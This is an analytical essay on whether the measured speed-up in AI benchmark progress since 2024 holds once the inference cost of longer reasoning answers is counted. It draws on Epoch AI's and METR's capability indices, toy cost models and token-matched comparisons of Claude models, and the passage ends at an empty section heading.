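# Does the measured acceleration of AI hold up once inference cost is taken into account?

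## What reasoning models changed about the cost of an answer

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 500-word page is roughly 670 tokens. Developers first train a model, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its continuations are useful, and then run it for customers. Running a trained model is called inference. Every extra token takes another round of calculation, so long answers cost more than short ones and providers charge by the token.

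In the first years of commercial chatbots, the length of an answer depended mostly on what the user wanted to read. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Other developers followed, and scores on capability tests began to climb faster. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that its index of frontier capability has grown by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Answers also became much longer, and the extra text costs money to generate even though users see little of it.

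### How o1 differed from earlier models

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches it to respond helpfully to requests. Users could already ask the original GPT-4 and similar models to reason step by step, which helped somewhat. But making the reasoning longer and longer added very little, as Epoch AI explained in a 2025 primer on reasoning models.

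To build reasoning models, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, lets it write out attempts, and rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. The reward adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text resembling the successful attempts becomes more likely. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the reward depended only on the final answer, not on the steps. Long chains of reasoning emerged anyway, and accuracy improved as they got longer. The primer cites an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning phase of R1's training, at a time when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model.

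OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported large gains over the model's predecessor, GPT-4o. The share of problems solved on a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American high-school students rose from 12% to 74%, and the score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 50.6% to 77.3%. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum computing setting for these tests, so the gains reflect both a change of model and a large change in the amount of computing used. The chart that showed o1's accuracy rising with computing had no numbers on the computing axis.

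The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and the writing of reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months. A jump in scores around that time is therefore hard to attribute to any one of them.

Customers can now control how much reasoning they buy. One way is a thinking budget, which caps the tokens a model may use for reasoning before it answers. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026) lists Google's version and an older one from Anthropic. OpenAI offers an effort setting, which ranges from "none" to "max" on some models and influences the length of the reasoning without fixing it. It also offers a separate cap on all the tokens a model generates. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the reasoning for one answer can take from a few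 hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 at first, because customers pay for the reasoning even if the model reaches the cap before it answers.

So a reasoning model has a separate score on a test for each setting, and each score has its own cost.

### The arithmetic of a bill

In its simplest form the cost of a task is the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token. Providers set separate prices for separate kinds of token, so the full version, which OpenAI prints on its rate card for business customers, has three terms:

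cost = (input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Input tokens are what the customer sends. Cached input tokens are text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse at a discount. Output tokens are what the model generates, including reasoning that the customer may never see, and they are usually much more expensive than the other two. OpenAI's late-2026 price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

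An answer can cost more even when the price per token falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, for half a cent. Its successor costs a fifth as much per token, $2 per million, but it reasons before answering and uses 30 times as many tokens. The answer now takes 15,000 tokens and costs three cents, six times as much as before. The example ignores the cost of processing the question, which is short.

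A newer model can also use fewer tokens to get the same result, while each token costs more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on the same mathematics test. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so the newer model's tokens were nearly three times as expensive.

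Caching matters most for agents, which work through a task in many steps and reread the accumulated record at each one. At the prices above, a step that takes in 200,000 tokens and generates 10,000 costs $2.00 if none of the input is cached. If 180,000 of the input tokens are cached, it costs about $0.63, excluding the cache storage fee. The model does the same work in both cases, so a cost per task is hard to interpret without a note on caching.

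Listed prices alone don't show whether the best models have become cheaper to use. OpenAI's *o1* page gives $60 per million output tokens, against $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra two years later. That is a third less per token, but the cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens each model needs.

### Why each further gain costs more than the last

More reasoning generally means better scores, but with a particular pattern. Over the middle of a test's range, scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the tokens spent:

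score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here *a* depends on the model and the test, and *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. Epoch AI's article cites the philosopher Toby Ord's rough reading of o1's chart, in which a hundredfold increase in inference computing raised accuracy from around 20% to around 80%. That makes *b* about 30 points. If a score of 20% cost $1 per question, 50% would cost $10 and 80% would cost $100.

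Charts of inference scaling usually put computing on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the amount used. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord argues that a straight line on such a chart shows costs rising exponentially for constant gains, even though it looks like steady progress.

Repeated guessing gives some intuition for why scores rise with the logarithm of compute. Suppose a model gets a question right in one attempt out of ten, and something can recognise a correct answer. Ten attempts then succeed about 65% of the time, because the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance for a single attempt. A question with a one-in-a-hundred chance needs about a hundred attempts for similar odds. If a test contains about as many one-in-ten questions as one-in-a-hundred and one-in-a-thousand questions,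 every tenfold increase in attempts brings a similar number within reach. A long chain of reasoning differs from repeated guessing, so the argument carries over only loosely, but the curves look alike. Ord notes that brute-force experiments also gave nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%, and that it is impossible to tell from o1's chart alone whether o1 did better than brute force. He guessed that it did.

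Large real tasks vary in difficulty in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the token budget, and that models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

The line cannot stay straight, because no score can pass 100%, and before that point a test may run out of questions that the model can solve at any length. The o1 announcement shows some of this flattening. With one attempt per problem, o1 got 74% on the mathematics exam. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring function raised it to 93%. The nine-point gain from 64 times as much sampling is small compared with what the same increase in computing gives in the middle of the curve, although voting among answers and reasoning for longer are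 different ways to use the computing.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence. It tested 19 open models on five tests and estimated the number of arithmetic operations behind each answer. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of computing and then levelled off, early on easy school mathematics and much later on competition problems and graduate-level science. Nearly all the models used more computing on the answers they got wrong than on those they got right, so a good part of the computing at the top of the curve goes into wrong answers. Most of the data points come from different models rather than from one model given different amounts of computing, so the study is better evidence about the accuracy available for a given amount of computing than about what extra reasoning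 does for any single model.

The token budget at which performance levels off also depends on the task. On AISI's cyber tasks, the latest models were still improving at budgets above 100 million tokens.

A new model can therefore score higher either because it is more accurate at every budget or because it uses a larger budget on much the same curve of accuracy against budget. Readers can't tell which of these happened from a single score per model.

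### Who pays for training and who pays for inference

Before reasoning models, most of the effort to improve scores went into training, which a developer pays for once and can spread over every answer the model gives. If a training run costs $100 million, each answer carries one cent of that cost when the model gives 10 billion answers, and a tenth of a cent when it gives 100 billion. The developer pays for inference again with each answer, so if the reasoning behind an answer costs three cents, it still costs three cents at the hundred-billionth answer.

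Software is expensive to develop but costs little to supply to each additional customer, and Ord argued that a shift towards inference would weaken that model for AI. When a test score rises because of better training, every user gets the improvement at little additional cost, but an improvement from longer reasoning has to be paid for again with each question. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that developers can push inference only so far before the result costs too much to be useful. It also warns that higher inference costs don't always mean longer reasoning on the same question, because models now take on larger tasks, which need more tokens whichever model does them.

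Epoch AI's reply to Ord was that the burden may not last, since the price of a given score falls quickly.

### What the provider charges and what the provider spends

So far "cost" has meant what the customer pays. The provider's cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and staff to generate the tokens, and this can diverge from the price.

The price of GPT-6 Astra's output varies twelvefold depending on the service used. A million output tokens cost $50 at the standard rate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the price is half that for the batch service, which is for work that can wait, and double for the fast mode. The fastest mode on the price list costs $300. Some of the spread probably reflects higher costs, since fast replies tie up more hardware, but some of it is surely ordinary commercial pricing, and OpenAI also runs temporary promotions.

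Competition and scarcity also affect prices. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* suggests that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of later proprietary models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing will drive up the price of frontier models even as the technology becomes more efficient. Price changes are therefore imperfect evidence of technical progress or its absence. Counting operations, as Prucs and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but outsiders can do so only for models whose design is public and must rely mostly on prices for the leading proprietary systems.

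### The tests, and the question

A few benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, recur throughout the literature on cost and capability:

- GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written for people with graduate training.
- MATH is a collection of competition problems, and the mock AIME imitates the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the high-school exam on which OpenAI tested o1.
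- SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problem reports from open-source software projects and checks its repairs by running tests on the code.
- FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems that range from advanced coursework to research level.
- ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that people find easy, in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

The most striking early example of an expensive record came on ARC-AGI, where OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 88% at its high-computing setting. Ord put the cost at about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, argue more generally that much recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with costlier models, so scores may misrepresent how much performance a dollar buys. Yet Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations,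 Falling Cost of Intelligence*, describes a simultaneous opposite trend, in which any given level of performance soon becomes much cheaper. How much of the acceleration since 2024 remains when one compares models at the same number of tokens, at the same price, or against the cost of human work? And is the gap growing between the best capability available at any price and the best that people can afford to use widely?

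## How the acceleration was measured, and what it would mean for it to survive

Most of the evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024 comes from two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The other is the time horizon, which the AI-testing non-profit METR bases on the length of the tasks a model can complete. Neither accounts for what the model's answers cost.

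### The two measures

No single benchmark can track models over many years, because weak models score close to zero on the hard tests and strong ones close to 100% on the easy tests. Epoch AI gets round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from whatever results exist. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula, which comes from educational testing:

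expected score = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the discrimination sets how steeply the expected score rises around that point. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

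Epoch AI reported that the best available score on this scale rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. That is an acceleration of roughly 90%. Its more recent estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace seems to have held in 2026 without rising further.

The early part of the trend is uncertain. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution about anything before 2023. Even GPT-4, from March 2023, has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That 18-point span is more than a year of progress at the new pace. The errors for neighbouring models are probably in the same direction, so the slope may be known more precisely than any single score.

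Epoch AI's table of scores also lists the settings it used for many of the models. It rated o1 at high effort, GPT-5.2 at a setting called "xhigh", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking. GPT-4 had no such setting. Many of the points after the break therefore come from models set to use a lot of inference compute.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, and on a larger share of shorter tasks.

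Horizons have grown exponentially, so METR reports their doubling time. Its original estimate was seven months, and METR's *Featured Research* describes generally similar rates across nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. Epoch AI found that the trend sped up by 40% in October 2024. A 40% speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

Later estimates show faster growth. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision that added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, puts growth at about 10 times a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about 3 times a year (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Newsroom America's *METR's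 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for the chart that METR replaced in November 2026.

Growth of 10 times a year is more than twice as fast as growth of 3 times a year on a logarithmic scale, so this is a much bigger acceleration than 40%. The two estimates put the break at different dates, and the revised tasks probably account for some of the difference too. METR's data support a speed-up, but its size depends heavily on the version of the data and the dates chosen.

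The newest data points are also the noisiest. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. That range covers almost four doublings, or well over a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. METR has since added much longer tasks, but its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

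### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to early data and checking which one best predicted the later data. This test is more demanding than drawing a steeper line through the last few points, which is easy to do with a noisy series.

Epoch AI used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It calculated the mathematics index from results on individual questions, using the same kind of S-shaped formula as for the ECI.

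Many releases in a short period can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. It kept only record-setting models in one version and the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in another. In the other two, it assigned a best score to every day, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a straight line between consecutive records. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

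Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each series. In the formulas below, *y* is the score, *t* is time in years and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a change of rate, or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with a breakpoint if the data favour it | At most one change in the trend |
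| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow, continuing acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Continuing acceleration |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | A rate that grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

The test is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed the later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again, until the end of the series. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months. The test penalises flexible curves that fit noise in the old data, because they predict later scores poorly. Epoch AI also removed single observations or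 blocks of data to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, a check it describes as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

For three of the four metrics, the winner was the pair of separate lines. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, followed by a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. But on any one metric several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not pin down a precise growth rate. This matters for forecasts. Two straight lines mean that progress sped up once and then carried on at the new rate, whereas an exponential or hyperbolic curve means that it keeps speeding up. (For the time horizon, which Epoch AI put on a logarithmic scale, even a straight line means exponential growth in hours.)

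The winning curve benefits somewhat from hindsight, because it separates models by whether they reason, a category that nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have known to use. Its success shows that the category fits past results well, but is weaker evidence that the next few years will follow the second line. Reasoning models also write far more tokens per answer, so separating them from other models largely separates models by cost too, though none of the eight curves includes a cost term.

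### The WeirdML exception

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test is unusually constrained, giving models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work, so it may not have sped up progress there.

WeirdML limits attempts and tools but doesn't fix the number of tokens, so a reasoning model can write much more than an older model before each attempt. Its results therefore don't show that the acceleration disappears once resources are held constant.

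Epoch AI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The three metrics that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. But a computer also scores the code in WeirdML, so automatic checking alone can't explain the difference. The explanation has to depend on the five attempts and the missing tools.

Alternatively, the test may have been too weak to detect a break, because WeirdML V2 has only about one year of data from before reasoning models. The handful of record scores from that year gives a very rough estimate of the old slope, which could hide even a doubling. It therefore seems unwise to put much weight on the exception in either direction. Running more models from 2023 on WeirdML V2 would help more than waiting for new releases, since the early slope is the one in doubt.

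Epoch AI itself warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weak at tasks requiring judgement, but we would need scores from several dates to tell whether their progress on such tasks has sped up.

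### Level, rate and change of rate

A level is a score at a given date, and a rate is the number of points gained per year. Acceleration is a rise in the rate, so measuring it requires at least two rates, one from before the supposed change and one from after. Models can set records, and progress can be very fast for years, without any acceleration.

The raw ECI scores jumped and then kept rising faster than before. In Epoch AI's table, the best score went from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 132.3 in May 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), or about 5.5 points a year. It then rose 10 points in seven months, to 142.3 in December 2024 (o1). By November 2025 it had reached 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro), a rate of nearly 13 points a year since o1. The exact rates depend on the choice of endpoints, but if the introduction of reasoning had only caused a jump, the old rate should have returned after o1.

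A simple model shows how spending could produce this pattern. Suppose that

score = a + g × time + b × log₁₀(cost)

where *a* is the starting score, *g* is the number of points gained per year at an unchanged cost per task, and *b* is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in that cost. The last term reflects the roughly logarithmic gains that models get from extra tokens, at least over a limited range. A July 2026 note on metrics by METR (2026) cautions that some relationships may follow a power law instead and others no consistent rule.

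Let *g* be 8 points a year and *b* be 5 points. These numbers and those in the table below are invented. In each case, the score starts at 120 and the cost per task stays at $1 for two years, and then something changes.

| Year | Cost rises tenfold once | Cost rises tenfold every year | *g* rises to 13, cost unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 ($1) | 120 ($1) | 120 ($1) |
| 1 | 128 ($1) | 128 ($1) | 128 ($1) |
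| 2 | 136 ($1) | 136 ($1) | 136 ($1) |
| 3 | 149 ($10) | 149 ($10) | 149 ($1) |
| 4 | 157 ($10) | 162 ($100) | 162 ($1) |
| 5 | 165 ($10) | 175 ($1,000) | 175 ($1) |

With a single tenfold rise in cost, the score gains 13 points in year 3 and then goes back to gaining 8 a year, so the acceleration doesn't last. A short record after a jump can still mislead, because someone who averaged the gains from year 2 to year 5 would get 9.7 points a year and might report a modest speed-up.

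The score rises by 13 points a year while the cost rises tenfold each year. The raw scores have accelerated, but all of the acceleration comes from higher spending. Once people stop paying ten times more each year, the rate falls back to 8 points a year.

In the last column, developers get better at building models, and the score rises by 13 points a year at the same $1 per task. This acceleration survives an adjustment for cost.

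The last two columns contain the same scores and differ only in cost, so fitting curves to the scores can't tell them apart, even with careful cross-validation. Subtracting 5 × log₁₀(cost) from each score separates them. The adjusted scores for years 3 to 5 are 144, 152 and 160 when the spending grows, and 149, 162 and 175 when *g* rises.

Testing for acceleration therefore requires measuring the cost-adjusted slope both before and after the break. Evidence that a given level of performance has become much cheaper since 2024 shows that cost-adjusted progress is fast, but not that it accelerated. Performance may have been getting cheaper just as quickly in 2023.

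The share of the acceleration that spending could explain also depends heavily on *b*. The measured rate rose from 8 to 15 ECI points a year, an increase of 7. If a tenfold increase in cost added 5 points, the cost per task would have to grow 25-fold every year to explain the whole rise. If it added 10 points, the cost would have to grow fivefold each year, and if it added 20, slightly more than twofold. The gain that Ord read off o1's chart, about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase, can't serve as *b* for the ECI because it measures scores on a single exam.

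Estimating *b* from the record models alone is hard, because newer models tend to be both better and more expensive per task. If cost always rises with release date, many combinations of *g* and *b* fit equally well. Running the same model at several budgets gives *b* directly. This is possible with recent models, which have effort settings and thinking budgets, but most models from before the break have no such controls.

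*b* itself probably also changed, since longer reasoning helped o1 far more than it had helped GPT-4. Suppose reasoning models had raised *b* from 0 to 5 and changed nothing else. The score would stay the same at $1 per task but rise by 15 points at $1,000. The measured progress would therefore depend on the budget, so anyone comparing models at a fixed cost has to state that cost. Dividing the credit between training and inference spending also becomes somewhat arbitrary, since the training made the extra tokens worth buying.

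### The later speed-up at Anthropic

The same distinctions apply to a more recent claim. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after an 11-week investigation into how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The capability measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

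That estimate is a growth rate of benchmark scores, and METR states it without adjusting for inference cost. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration, but the newer models may also use more tokens on each task, as in the toy case where the cost rises tenfold every year. There is no particular evidence that they use enough extra tokens to explain a near doubling. Even so, the 1.9 should be treated as unadjusted for cost. Outsiders will struggle to make the adjustment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

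The figure also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. He argues that internal models, which the public can't use, rule this out. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, counts three such models, all better than anything Anthropic had released.

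METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Shortly after that assessment came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). He argues that the 2024 break in the ECI was a break in OpenAI's models, with no matching change at Anthropic. Anthropic's own rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and its models then caught up with the frontier. On this view, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, rather than the frontier as a whole speeding up twice, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

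Similar ratios at two companies are weak evidence of a common cause, especially with data this noisy. But if nostalgebraist is right, the Anthropic figure reflects the 2024 acceleration rather than a second one, and the doubts about inference cost apply to both measurements in the same way.

### An index has no natural unit

Everything so far assumes that a one-point rise on the index represents the same gain in capability at 125 as at 150, but Lewis argues that nothing guarantees this. The ECI counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50% to 73% because of the S-shaped function in its formula. A different S-shaped function might fit the results just as well but make those two gains unequal. Benchmark results show reasonably well which of two models is better, but they are a much weaker guide to the size of the difference.

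A change of slope can therefore come from the choice of scale alone. Suppose the best model's score rises by a steady 8 points a year, and the scale is then redrawn so that every point above 132 counts double. The models stay in the same order, but progress appears to accelerate from 8 to 16 points a year once the best model passes 132.

Lewis suggests how something like this might have happened by accident. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. In the ECI's own estimates, the newer benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones, so a small improvement in a model produces a large change in its score on them. The formula is supposed to correct for this, but it can only do so if the S-shape is the same for every benchmark, which Lewis doubts.

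METR's data may have a similar break, because the original set combined very short software actions with much longer tasks. The trend steepens at about the point where models complete the short ones. Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability because a model has to get many steps right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 36% of the time, and raising its reliability to 98% lifts that to 67%. If both measures accelerate in 2024 because of the tests researchers chose, their agreement is not independent confirmation that AI progress sped up.

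Lewis's account also fits WeirdML, a single test with lower discrimination that shows no bend. But WeirdML's short early record limits its value as evidence on his account as much as on Epoch AI's, and Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. A real speed-up and a stretched scale could both have contributed.

Measuring capability in minutes doesn't solve the problem. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If minutes measured capability directly, the 426-minute gain from one minor version change would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that, so minutes must be transformed somehow to measure capability, and there is no agreed way to do it.

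The objection makes it hard to take "90% faster" as an exact statement about capability. It does less damage to comparisons of cost. Whether a new model reaches an old score for a tenth of the money doesn't depend on how anyone draws the scale. In the toy model, holding the score fixed while time passes gives

yearly fall in log₁₀(cost) = g / b

With *g* at 8 and *b* at 5, the ratio *g*/*b* is 1.6, so the cost of a given score falls by 1.6 factors of ten, or about 40-fold, a year. Stretching part of the scale to twice its length doubles both *g* and *b* there, which leaves the ratio the same. A change in the ratio after 2024 could come from *g*, *b* or both, but not from redrawing the scale.

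## Comparing models at the same number of tokens

In a fixed-token comparison, two models use the same number of tokens per task, so neither can score higher just by writing more. The comparison also leaves out prices, which companies change for commercial reasons. If scores kept rising quickly at a constant number of tokens, part of the acceleration since 2024 would come from better models rather than longer answers.

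Researchers make this comparison in several ways. The simplest is to switch off a reasoning model's thinking and compare its short answers with an older model's. Another is to leave the thinking on and cap both models at the same number of tokens. A third is to let a model without reasoning attempt each question repeatedly until it has used as many tokens as a reasoning model uses for one long answer.

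When a model makes repeated attempts at a question, someone has to choose among the answers. Many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. This is fair for code or formal proofs, where a machine can pick out a correct attempt. For most other questions it overstates the model's usefulness, because a user who gets 20 different answers doesn't know which one to believe. Taking the most common answer avoids this problem but gives a lower score.

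A token cap is also a poor guide to how many tokens a model uses. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a test of four model families on multiple-choice questions, models at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed. Increasing the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens raised accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because Sonnet 4 already does some reasoning in its ordinary answers.

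Turning reasoning "off" doesn't mean the same thing for every model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five model families and notes that the lowest setting on one of Google's Gemini models still allows a little reasoning. A sound comparison therefore has to count the tokens each model used, whatever its setting.

For its original time horizon study, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off, rather than giving each model the same number. In a later note, METR described this as roughly the score at the highest reasonable level of spending, which has no clear value for a model whose score keeps rising with spending. The note also describes the alternative of fixing a score and comparing how much spending each model needs to reach it. On a chart of score against tokens, a fixed-token comparison measures the vertical gap between two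 models' curves, and a fixed-score comparison measures the horizontal gap. The horizontal gap is finite only if both models can reach the score.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Two analyses from 2025 use the same pair of Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no separate thinking phase, while 3.7 can answer with or without one. Anthropic described 3.7 without thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5, so both analyses assume that 3.7 is essentially 3.5 plus reasoning training.

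In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement as reasoning. They began by fitting an S-shaped curve of test score against pre-training compute for one company's ordinary models. They then took a reasoning model's score and read off the curve how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match it. Dividing by the compute behind the model's non-reasoning counterpart gives the compute-equivalent gain:

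compute-equivalent gain = compute an ordinary model would need for the new score ÷ compute used for the old model

Suppose ordinary models score 50% with one unit of pre-training compute and 75% with ten units. If reasoning training raises the one-unit model's score to 75%, the gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, even though the reasoning training may have used little compute.

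Ho and Berg found that OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 times over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and they thought reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute. The estimates for the two Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

Ho and Berg also used the Claude models to estimate roughly how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer answers. They attributed the step from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 without thinking to training, and the step from there to 3.7 with thinking to longer answers. The two contributions were about equal. In a tenfold gain, each would account for a factor of about 3.2, since the factors multiply.

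But Ho and Berg reported that 3.7 produced two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with its thinking off, and that switching the thinking on multiplied the total by another 10 to 20. Some of the gain they attributed to training may therefore have come from longer answers. They noted this themselves and called their estimates highly uncertain.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord used Epoch AI's data to correct for the difference in length. He plotted each model's score against its average number of output tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. The results for 3.7, from no thinking up to the largest thinking budget, lay close to a straight line, and the single point for 3.5 fell a little below it.

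The correction takes two readings from this chart. The vertical distance from the point for 3.5 up to the line is the gain at equal tokens, because it compares the two models at the same answer length. The climb along the line from there to the highest score for 3.7 is the gain from using more tokens. Ord did this for three tests, including the hardest level of MATH, and got these results in percentage points:

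| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The second gain took about 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. Ord concluded that most of the benefit of reasoning training came from the longer answers it made worthwhile, and that those answers cost money every time the model is used.

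The MATH figures help explain why Ord's split differs from Ho and Berg's. A gain of 28 points for 30 times the tokens is about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, using two to three times as many tokens would add 6 to 9 points. The step from 3.5 to 3.7 without thinking would then be 12 to 15 points, or 35% to 44% of the total gain of 34, including the effect of length, and 6 points, or 18%, excluding it. The rest of the disagreement comes from the units, because Ho and Berg divided equivalent compute while Ord divided percentage points.

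At 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the six-point gain is worth about as much as doubling them, so 3.7 should match 3.5 with roughly half as many. The two models came out only four months apart, so this could be fast progress even though six points is a small share of the 28-point jump. One pair of releases can't establish an annual rate.

### How far the split can be trusted

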